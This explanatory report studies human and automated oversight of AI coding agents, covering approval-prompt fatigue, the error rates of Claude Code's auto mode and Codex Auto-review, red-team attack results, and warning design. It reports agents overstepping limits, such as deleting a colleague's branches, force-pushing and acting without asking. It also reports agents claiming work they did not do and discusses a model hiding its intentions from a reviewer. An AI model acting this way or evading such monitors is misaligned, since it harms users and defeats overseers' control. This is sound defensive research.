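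Time pressure makes it harder to read each request carefully. In interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, Salerno and colleagues found that people adjust their scrutiny to the time they have, the importance of the task, the possible consequences and their trust in the agent. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 80% said finishing tasks faster was one reason they used them. According to Anthropic, prompts can require dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. At 30 seconds each, 100 decisions would take up 50 minutes of the time a developer hoped to save.

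### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts concern safe commands, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that many users click without reading, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do.

A user's approval rate alone doesn't show whether they catch dangerous commands. Suppose one prompt in 100 is dangerous. A careful user who refuses every dangerous command, and 2% of the harmless ones because they would rather do the work differently, approves 97% of prompts. A careless user who refuses only 13.6% of the dangerous commands and 2.9% of the harmless ones also approves 97%. Someone can tell these users apart only by knowing which commands were dangerous, as the experimenters did when they planted one.

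Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they don't accept everything it shows them. But many of these rejections are probably requests for another approach and have nothing to do with danger. Unlike a command, a plan arrives before the work starts and concerns choices on which people have opinions, and rejecting it usually leads to a better plan. The contrast between plans and commands is consistent with people reading plans more closely, but it doesn't prove that they do.

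The 97% also leaves out every command that ran without a prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. About 62% of users had at some point switched to the mode that bypasses approvals or clicked "don't ask again" on commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. If the users who most dislike prompts have stopped seeing them, those who still answer them may be more careful than average.

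*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming people's files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, which some did to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt contained too little information, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, an instruction to run a setup script looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains, so a user could read the whole prompt and still approve something harmful. These reports can't be used to estimate how often approval fails, because people don't report cases where an approval prompt prevented harm.

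Salerno and colleagues warn tool makers not to treat repeated approvals as a sign of a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. The same caution applies to Hedwig.

### More experience, fewer approvals

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that experienced users used automatic approval more and also interrupted more often, and took this as a sign of active monitoring. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, and argues that these users grant much more freedom without intervening much more often.

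The comparison may also combine the effects of experience with differences in who became a heavy user. Anthropic's data on automatic approval covered people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted more automation from the start. Anthropic also notes that Claude Code required manual approval by default, so some of the change may come from people adjusting the settings to their preference.

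People were also less involved in harder work. On Anthropic's public interface, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions are appropriate if the agent makes fewer mistakes, but none of these figures include the mistakes people missed.

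### What developers read instead

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 worked at Microsoft, like the researchers. The developers set limits before a task, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the result afterwards, but they rarely watched the agent while it worked. The researchers suspect this was because the developers gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly and were easy to test.

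The developers also used four shortcuts when they reviewed finished work:

- They judged the work by the agent's plan. "I don't care what it does in between," one of them said. This fails when the agent departs from the plan.
- They accepted code that passed its tests. Tests show only what somebody thought to check, and every test could pass after an agent had deleted a colleague's branches.
- They skimmed the changes, the agent's explanations or its summary for anything odd. A summary can hide the problem if the agent has misunderstood its own work.
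- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One had released a feature in the programming language Go after a month's acquaintance with it, having read every line and found that they "looked legit".

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as a necessary response to having more output than anyone can read, rather than as laziness. The developers adjusted their effort to the stakes. One read and approved every line of code for larger systems, while others let the agent work unsupervised on prototypes. The interviews can't show how many errors developers missed by using each shortcut, and developers at one well-resourced company in 2025 may not be typical of people who use agents now.

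Developers who read an agent's code carefully do not seem to take the same care with its approval prompts. Wu and colleagues surveyed developers in August and September 2026 and kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, rushed answers and other unusable responses. They asked how often developers approved seven types of action without close review, from running destructive commands to using the internet. Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance.

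Developers who knew about the dangers didn't review actions more closely either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear of more incidents and see more prompts. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny for six of the seven types of action.

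All of these answers are self-reported, and approving a harmless action without reading it closely does no damage, so the survey can't show how many of these developers would have approved something dangerous. Developers who inspected diffs, line-by-line displays of what changed, less often approved destructive commands, changes to live systems, or access to secrets and personal data without checking them closely.

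### Failures that are hard to notice

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied failures in which an agent handles a task in a way its user did not expect. They collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities, and used a language model to find 4,367 that described such a failure. These posts contained 6,623 separate instances, which they sorted into 23 categories. The largest category, at 15.4%, was agents that kept running without making progress. In 11.5% of instances, the agent departed from the expected course of work, such as an agreed plan, which is a problem for anyone who reviews only the plan. Agents took consequential actions without asking in 4.2% of instances and asked needlessly in 1.2%.

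These shares reflect what people post about, not how often agents fail. Users can't report failures they didn't notice, and the language model missed about a third of the failures that human readers found in a sample.

Mittal and colleagues then recruited 73 experienced users, who each read scenarios for five of the categories and rated how serious and how noticeable each failure would be. Categories with higher seriousness ratings tended to have lower noticeability ratings (a rank correlation of −0.61, where −1 would be a perfect inverse order). Bypassing a security control had the highest average seriousness rating, 4.2 out of 5. The failures that participants rated as both serious and hard to notice also included taking a consequential action without asking and reporting work that the agent had not done.

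An approval prompt cannot help if the agent never asks for approval, unless the harness forces the request. The correlation between how serious people rated a failure and how hard they thought it would be to notice is based on their expectations, with only 14 to 17 raters for each category, and nobody measured whether they would have noticed the failures. Some may have rated a failure as serious because it seemed hidden. People who had experienced a failure considered it less serious and easier to notice than people who had only imagined it.

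Participants rated needless requests for permission among the least serious failures, at 1.9 out of 5. But they were rating a single scenario, and the harm from needless prompts builds up with repetition.

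## Can software decide which actions reach a person?

Most approval prompts concern harmless actions, so a designer could let software answer those and leave the rest to the operator. A well-documented example is Claude Code's auto mode, in which an automated reviewer blocks actions or lets them run. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it in March 2026 as a safer option for developers who had been turning off all prompts.

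### How auto mode sorts actions

In the March design, actions that cannot change anything, such as file searches, run without review. So do edits to files inside the project and any action that one of the user's permission rules allows. The reviewer checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and the start of any subagent.

Auto mode sets aside users' broad rules, such as those that allow any Python program, because they would let the most damaging commands skip the reviewer. It keeps narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* warns that even a narrow rule can let through a destructive option its writer did not foresee. To avoid this, users can send every shell command to the reviewer, but each command then has to wait for a decision.

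The review has two stages. In the first, a model outputs only yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt. Most actions pass this filter and run immediately. Only flagged actions go to the second stage, where the model processes the same material again and reasons before it decides. The two stages differ only in their final instruction, so the second can reuse most of the computation from the first.

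The model applies a written policy, which by default had more than twenty rules for blocking actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the organisation, weakening security and changing shared systems. The policy also listed exceptions and described what the user trusts, which at first was only the current project. The model must judge an action by its effects, however the command is worded, and treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Under these rules, auto mode would block the agent from deleting the fourteen branches, because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible.

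### What the reviewer reads

The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because the agent might convince the reviewer that the user already approved something. It also withholds tool results, since an attacker's text would most likely arrive in them. A separate program scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if something looks like a planted instruction.

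The reviewer did worse on a set of overreaching actions when Anthropic also gave it the explanations and tool results. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions the user had plainly asked for, because it did not have the user's request.

A reviewer shown so little lacks relevant facts. In the branch case, it would receive the delete command but not the list the server returned, so it could not detect that two branches held a colleague's work. It would have to rely on a cautious rule about vague requests.

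Subagents cause a related problem because the main agent's instructions look like the user's own to a reviewer watching only the subagent. Auto mode therefore reviews the task when the main agent delegates it, while the user's request is still visible. It reviews the subagent's actions again at the end and attaches a warning to the results if it finds a problem.

### What happens after a block

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer way without working around the block. The user does not have to do anything. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

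This rule counts blocks regardless of how serious the blocked actions are. If the reviewer blocked 0.4% of actions at random, it would take about 5,000 reviewed actions to reach twenty blocks, and three in a row would almost never happen. A referral therefore usually means that the agent keeps attempting something the reviewer blocks. According to Anthropic, this usually happens because the reviewer lacks information about the company's systems. If the agent tried once to delete a live database, the reviewer would block the action and the user would be notified, but not asked to decide. Auto mode therefore mostly decides which actions run, and it rarely refers one to a person.

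### The March error rates

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 tool calls from its own employees' work, 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data where it should not go.

| | Employees' tool calls: false alarm rate | Real overreaching actions: miss rate | Artificial data leaks: miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
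| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through about one in nine of the overreaching actions the filter had caught.

The 17% is about nine actions out of 52, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The real rate could also be worse because the 52 cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes overreaching actions that nobody noticed, and an automated reviewer might well miss some of those too.

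In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had written "clean up the PR", meaning a pull request (a set of proposed changes to shared code). The reviewer treated this as consent to a force push, which overwrites a branch's history on the server. In other cases, the reviewer treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as covering the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

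If the user is the person asked about the force push, they already know what they meant, which the reviewer can only infer. They could still approve it without reading.

### How many blocks are right?

A false alarm rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but most blocks can still be mistakes if dangerous actions are rare. If p is the share of actions that are dangerous, h the catch rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of blocks that are correct is:

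p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f)

Anthropic gives no figure for how often actions are dangerous, but suppose 1 in 1,000 is. Among 100,000 reviewed actions, 100 would be dangerous. The first stage would flag about 93 of them along with 8,490 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its flags would be right. After the second stage, 83 dangerous actions and 400 harmless ones would still be blocked, so about 17% of the blocks would be right.

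| Assumed share of dangerous actions | Correct flags after the first stage | Correct blocks after both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

The calculation also combines a miss rate from the 52 overreaching actions with a false-alarm rate from the employees' ordinary work. The miss rate is uncertain because it comes from so few actions, but this uncertainty has a modest effect on the result. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, raising the miss rate from 9% to 30% lowers the share of blocks that are correct only from about 19% to 15%. The assumed share of dangerous actions has a much larger effect.

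At the middle rate, a person who had to answer every block would find that five out of six were false alarms. Auto mode avoids this by returning blocks to the agent. A false alarm then usually leads to one retry, so auto mode can work despite many of them. Because so many blocks can be false alarms, the number of blocks is a poor measure of safety. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, included a block, and treats this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. It may be, but the count does not separate correct blocks from false alarms.

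Better rules can help software catch more dangerous actions while raising fewer false alarms. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested 22 specialised models and two general ones on 2,643 artificial tool calls, labelled against 28 rules. When the rules came with examples of what they did and did not cover, the catch rate rose on all 23 models still available for that comparison, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points, and false alarms fell on 21 of them. One model's catch rate rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, and the share of 252 harmless actions it flagged fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. Beno works for a company that sells approval software, and real tool calls may be harder to judge. Even with the improved rates, only about 2% of that model's flags would be right if 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous. It would still be useful as a first filter because it took only about an eighth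 of a second per decision.

### What changed after March

By August, Anthropic had added a category of actions that the reviewer should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. To run one, the user has to leave auto mode or type the command themselves. The reviewer also receives more facts without having to rely on the agent's account. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes, Claude Code checks the project for them and reports the result to the reviewer. The reviewer can also receive information about whether an upload's destination is public or private. However, the check for unsaved changes would not reveal who owns a branch on the server.

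*Shall We Approve?* (2026) uses a harness that rolls back a command if the reviewer blocks it. In principle, this lets the reviewer judge what the command did to the files instead of predicting its effects from the text. This would not work for an email, which can't be rolled back once sent.

The rules on consent have become stricter. According to Anthropic, a user who wants to lift a block now has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is not enough, because it doesn't say which branch. An approval also normally covers only one action. These rules address the typical miss, but they probably also block more actions the user did want. Anthropic also warns that if a user says "don't push" early in a long session, the reviewer can lose that instruction when the software condenses the conversation to save space. A written deny rule isn't lost this way.

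Other changes gave the agent more freedom. In March, the default policy blocked pushing code directly to a project's main branch. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* shows that by September the agent could push to almost any branch of the current project, though the reviewer still checked what it was sending. In March, an unattended run ended when it reached the limit on blocked actions. By September, the software blocked the action and let the agent continue.

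In September, the automated reviewer alone judged commands to delete a whole home folder or the root of a disk. By November, according to Anthropic, Claude Code showed the user a prompt in the terminal for these commands, with a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, the command does not run. After three unanswered prompts, Claude Code stops prompting and refuses such commands immediately. This gives the user a chance to decide without holding up an overnight run.

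Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack the reviewer. After revisions, the reviewer missed 7% of Apollo's artificial attacks, down from 12%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the revised reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. These results cover deliberate attacks, so they don't update the 17%, which concerned agents that overreached while trying to help.

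### Harm in flagged sessions

The comparison of flagged sessions comes closer to ordinary use. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic's grading model scored the severity of the harm from 0 to 10, and "serious" meant at least 7. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level tested. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

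Users had chosen their own mode, which could explain some of the gap. The flagging alone could also produce a gap, even if the two modes were equally harmful. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 63 of which contain serious unrequested harm, and the safety software flags all 63 in each mode. If it flags 1,000 manual sessions in total, 6.3% of those flagged contain serious unrequested harm. If it flags 2,625 auto mode sessions because it reacts to more minor problems there, the share is 2.4%. Anthropic does not give the number of sessions or the share flagged in each mode, so this remains possible.

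A model acting as the judge has to interpret consent to decide whether a user had asked for a harmful action, and the automated reviewer failed most often at that same task. If the two models make similar mistakes, the judge could record some of the reviewer's misses as harm the user requested, which would make auto mode look safer. Human readers could check a sample for this. The comparison is consistent with the experiment with 1,053 testers, but it cannot establish that auto mode cut serious harm by more than half.

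### Codex reviews what leaves the sandbox

OpenAI's Auto-review for Codex lets an agent take any action the sandbox permits without review, and a separate agent judges requests to go beyond it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would all have gone to a person under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

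OpenAI's reviewer, unlike Anthropic's, also reads tool results and the messages the agent shows the user. It does not read the agent's private reasoning. If the agent had listed the branches with their authors, this reviewer could see that two belonged to a colleague. Reading tool results also makes it more exposed to misleading text. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer can look up missing information itself but seldom does.

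After a refusal, the agent has to find a materially safer alternative or ask the user. The turn ends after three refusals in a row or ten among its last 50 reviews. The user can approve one refused action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse if the policy does not let users override that kind of refusal, so the software has the final say on those actions in this mode. OpenAI also lets the reviewer approve high-risk actions when it judges that the user has sufficiently authorised them.

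Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overreaching. Anthropic's reviewer caught 83%, but those cases were real, so the comparison doesn't show that Codex's reviewer is better. Anthropic's reviewer also did better on artificial cases than on real ones, although its artificial cases were of a different kind. The 99.1% approval rate doesn't measure false alarms, since some or all of the refusals may have been correct.

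In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against Codex with Auto-review and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review. Without a reviewer, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's model, so Auto-review reduced successful attacks by about 70%. An average of only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models without a reviewer, so the test could show very little about what auto mode added.

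Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review does not protect against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions.

### Watching a whole run

Even an honest agent can cause harm through steps that each look acceptable. Suppose a user asks an agent to cut a company's computing bill, and it shuts down one idle server after another. A reviewer could reasonably approve every shutdown, and the company would find out on the next busy day that it had no spare capacity.

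Repeated attempts add to this problem. If every attempt at a forbidden action had an independent 17% chance of passing review, an agent that tried three times would succeed at least once 43% of the time. The real figure should be lower because a reviewer is likely to give similar attempts the same verdict, but long runs still give an agent more opportunities.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company ran into this with a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model did things that earlier tests had not revealed, and the company suspended access to it. OpenAI then trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions so far. If the model appears to be getting around one of the user's constraints, the monitor pauses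 the session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

This monitor comes closer than auto mode to deciding what reaches a person. Auto mode refers a session to the user after a fixed number of blocked actions, while the monitor can refer one because of where the work seems to be heading, even if no step has been blocked.

OpenAI tested the monitor and the other new safeguards by rerunning a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. However, the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the reruns, and OpenAI gives neither a catch rate nor a false alarm rate. It says the first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since been reducing needless interruptions. In August, OpenAI paused part of its model training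 for two weeks, partly to extend its monitoring there, according to its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

### Saving attention or removing the person?

One argument for automated review is that it prompts people less often. Trębacz and colleagues argue that constant prompts make users less safe, because users respond by switching to full access, writing rules that allow almost anything, or approving commands they do not understand. An automated reviewer that handles 717 of 720 requests leaves the operator time to think about the other three. It also applies the same scrutiny throughout a session, whereas the paid testers' attention faded.

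The objection is that some decisions belong to the user, however well software imitates them. Only the user knows which branches they meant. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so the user is less likely to be asked. An operator who is rarely consulted may also lose track of the work, as research on automation would predict, and then struggle to judge the few cases that do reach them.

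How much auto mode helps depends largely on how carefully the user would otherwise have reviewed actions. In March, Anthropic wrote that it was a substantial improvement for people who had turned prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approved every action. Auto mode has since become the default for both groups. The experiment with paid testers suggests that careful reviewers are a minority, but the March assessment still applies to them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

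Sending more actions to a person would not necessarily help. Suppose that, in the base-rate example of 100,000 actions, Claude Code asked the user about each of the 483 blocked actions instead of blocking it. If users refused only 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as the testers did, they would stop 11 and approve the other 72. They might refuse more of them with so few prompts, but the software would have blocked any that they approved.

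Referring an action to a person adds protection only when the software would otherwise have let it run. Asking the user about every action that the first stage flagged and the second released would be impractical, because it would take about 8,100 prompts to reveal about 10 dangerous actions. It seems more promising to ask only about actions that the reviewer classifies as dangerous but is about to allow because it infers that the user agreed. Most of the misses Anthropic examined were of this kind, and asking the user a specific question, such as "Did you mean to overwrite the shared branch?", could settle each one. Anthropic does not say how many harmless actions would also fall into this group, so the number of extra prompts is unknown.

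Users can already decide in advance which actions need a person, instead of relying on the software to recognise them during the run. Anthropic's ask rules make Claude Code always prompt the user before a given command, such as pushing code, and the reviewer cannot approve it for them. In Yan's experiment, however, people who wrote such rules approved most of the unrequested actions that came back to them. Ask rules are therefore best kept for a few commands whose consequences the user will stop to consider, such as deleting branches on a shared server.

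## How should a risk be shown to the operator?

A prompt fails if the operator can't tell from it what will happen, even if it appears only for a few dangerous commands. For the branch clean-up, a coding agent might show the delete command, fourteen branch names and the question "Allow this command?" without mentioning that two of the branches hold a colleague's unfinished work.

A useful warning gives the exact target, the effect, whether anyone can undo it, what the user authorised, what is still uncertain, and the choices open. Rewritten in this way, the prompt could read:

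> Delete 14 branches from the team's shared server?
>
> Two hold unmerged work by Dana, who changed both yesterday: payment-retry and invoice-export. The other 12 are already merged.
>
> Deleting a branch removes it for the whole team. The server keeps no backup.
>
> You asked the agent to "clean up old branches". You did not mention the shared server.
>
> Not known: whether Dana has copies on her own machine.
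>
> Choices: delete the 12 merged branches / tag all 14, then delete them / choose from the list / delete nothing

The two branches that matter come first, so an operator who stops reading early still sees them. Quoting the request lets the person who wrote it notice that the agent has gone further than they meant. The first option completes most of the clean-up safely, whereas with only "yes" and "no", the operator would have to choose between losing Dana's work and giving up the whole clean-up.

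This warning takes roughly 25 seconds to read, so a team can afford such detail only for the few actions that deserve it.

### What people miss in a long trace

The warning can be short because software has already picked out the two branches. Someone who returns to a finished run usually gets a trace of everything the agent did and has to find the problem alone. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues examined how well people do this with Magentic-UI in three studies of 12 technology workers each.

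In the first, each participant ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a pizza in a shopping cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and work out what a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could read the trace, open screenshots and watch the browser. Excluding runs that hit technical faults or ran out of time, the person and agent together got the pizza wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipes wrong in five of ten, and the passes wrong in ten of twelve.

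The errors were small but changed the answer. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them went on to reach the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two people noticed this assumption, one because Magentic-UI prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

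Nine of the 12 people found the text and screenshots too long, repetitive or hard to understand. Some had doubts but still didn't check. One saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

### A flowchart, a cited summary or a checklist

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation design explained the answer in a paragraph with links to screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one completed, and then the agent's assumptions. The full trace was also always available.

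Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged three finished tasks with each design. The agent's answer was wrong in two of the three.

| Design | Wrong answers: judged correctly | Right answers: judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The specification was best at exposing errors, but each task took over two minutes longer with it. Participants also went back to the original trace eight times with the specification, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation design. This extra checking may have helped them find errors.

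Each design had its own tasks, so the specification's errors may have been easier to spot. The gap between the specification and the flowchart is only six answers out of 23. On average, participants liked the specification best and the original trace least, but they put the original trace first for helping them check an answer.

### Faster searches, the same number of errors

The third study tested an interface that linked the checklist to the trace. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the participant to the relevant text and screenshot, and a symbol showed whether each requirement was met, contradicted or unknown. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

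Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as effect sizes, which express a difference in units of the usual spread between measurements. They use Hedges' g:

g = (new average − old average) / standard deviation × a correction for small samples

When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 271 seconds on average with the ordinary trace and 230 with the new interface. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the 41-second difference is −0.67 standard deviations, or −0.65 after the correction. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If one search with each interface were picked at random, the one with the new interface would be faster about two times in three. Over all answers, right and wrong, participants were only 12 seconds faster with the new interface (g = −0.29).

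Accuracy rose from 73% with the ordinary trace to 77% with the new interface (g = 0.18), or two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants identified 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with either display. The improvement came entirely from participants accepting two more right answers.

Participants' average confidence when they missed an error also rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale (g = 0.85), giving them less reason to look again.

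With 12 people, all of these figures are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.85 runs from 0.01 to 1.88, or from almost no effect to a very large one. The intervals for all the other effects include zero, so even the faster error-finding could be due to chance. The interval for confidence is probably too narrow, because it treats 22 missed errors as independent when they came from at most 12 people. It is also one of nine intervals, and if none of the nine effects were real and the measurements were independent, there would still be a 37% chance that at least one interval excluded zero.

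An experiment comparing two separate groups would need nearly 500 people in each to have a good chance of detecting an effect on accuracy as small as 0.18. Participants in the study could also use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which several said they wouldn't do in everyday life. This may have hidden a difference.

### Why a sensible process misleads

In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". But visiting the aquarium's website, finding the prices and adding them up is a sensible method even if the agent reads the wrong price. The flowchart emphasized the process most, and people found the fewest errors with it.

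A sensible-looking process is weak evidence that an answer is right, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose 70% of an agent's answers are right, and its process looks sensible for 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. Seeing a sensible process then raises the probability that an answer is right from 70% to only 71%. A separate check of the real result is much stronger evidence. If the check agrees with the agent for 99% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, agreement raises the probability from 70% to 98%.

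The agent's own account should therefore appear beside evidence that the agent didn't write. For the participant who trusted the agent's log of the shopping cart, a display reading "Agent's log: 3 items. Cart: 2 items" would have shown the mismatch without any searching. For a file, the harness can compare the versions saved before and after the run instead of repeating the agent's claim that it changed one line. In the branch warning, the names and dates come from the server, and the agent's word "stale" doesn't appear.

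The researchers in the third study based the checklist's symbols on the agent's own account, so the checklist lacked this independence. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist showed a green tick. The researchers suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence.

The operator or the software has to compare the attached evidence with the claim. Some participants were reassured just because there was evidence, and others didn't open every screenshot. In the third study, nine of the 12 participants checked parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and often missed an error elsewhere. Software should make the comparison where it can and report any difference. It can do this for a cart or a file, but not for a question like whether a hotel suits the traveller.

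The display should also show what the agent failed to find. One participant preferred the specification because the other designs displayed confidence in a result "when there really wasn't any". Another suggested listing the assumptions in order of importance. For the aquarium, "youth price not found, estimated" would go at the top.

### Three levels of transparency

Researchers who work on military robots had already studied how much an agent should reveal about itself. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) proposed a three-level model based on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness.

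| Level | What the operator sees | In the branch example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's state, goal and proposed action | Delete 14 shared branches |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | Their names match a pattern for old work |
| 3 | The predicted outcome and its uncertainty | The team will lose two unmerged branches unless Dana has copies |

In Endsley's theory, each level of awareness builds on the one below, but a display can skip a level. For an urgent decision, for example, Chen and colleagues say it may be enough to show the proposed action and its likely outcome. They also stress that transparency need not increase trust, because an operator who learns that an agent is unreliable should trust it less. The aim is for people to accept good proposals and reject bad ones.

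In one of the main tests, *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), participants directed several unmanned vehicles while an agent recommended a first and a second plan for each mission. The agent was wrong in three of every eight missions. Participants performed better as the display showed more levels, and their workload and response time did not increase.

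A later experiment separated the two kinds of mistake an operator can make. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, had 131 students choose between two unmanned vehicles for each of 200 missions. Software recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. Students saw a basic display for half of the missions, and for the other half they also saw how the software had scored each vehicle and what it expected to happen.

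With the fuller display, students accepted right advice more often (about 91% of the time, up from 86%), decided about a second faster, and reported a lower workload. But they rejected wrong advice barely more often (73%, up from 72%). For someone reviewing an agent's work, this corresponds to a false alarm rate that falls from 14% to 9% and a catch rate that barely changes. The checklist for Magentic-UI had a similar effect, as people rejected fewer right answers but caught no more wrong ones.

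The fuller display showed the software's mistakes as missing symbols or wrong numbers, so the students could have caught more of them. They also became more inclined to agree with the software. A detailed explanation may make advice look well supported to someone who doesn't check the details. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* suggests that operators might do better with the extra information but no recommendation, since earlier experiments usually provided both together.

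Other tests have had mixed results. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments, eight of which used the three-level model. Of the nine that measured situation awareness, some found an improvement and others no effect. Only two found a higher workload. The benefits were clearest when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it and could step in. But 12 of the 17 used people with no expertise in the work, such as students. *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* (Rajabiyazdi) combined ten studies and found no conclusive evidence that transparency improves performance on average.

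Where information appears may also matter. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) reports three experiments in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, licensed operators responded faster to faults and reported less workload when displays showed automatic activity next to the equipment concerned. Separate screens about a plant-wide automated system brought no clear benefit, and operators noticed fewer process deviations. The automation also differed, so the separate screens may not have caused the weaker results. It still seems sensible to put a warning about Dana's branches in the approval prompt instead of on a separate safety page.

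### Does it help to show the system's confidence?

Tatasciore and colleagues also tested confidence labels. For 67 of the 131 students, the software labeled each recommendation as either "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The students knew that highly confident advice was right 90% of the time and somewhat confident advice 60%.

The labels made no overall difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust, but they did affect which advice students accepted. When the label showed high confidence, students accepted 91% of the software's correct advice, compared with 87% when it showed lower confidence. But high-confidence labels also made students less likely to catch the software's mistakes. They rejected 64% of wrong advice labelled high confidence, compared with 74% of wrong advice labelled lower confidence.

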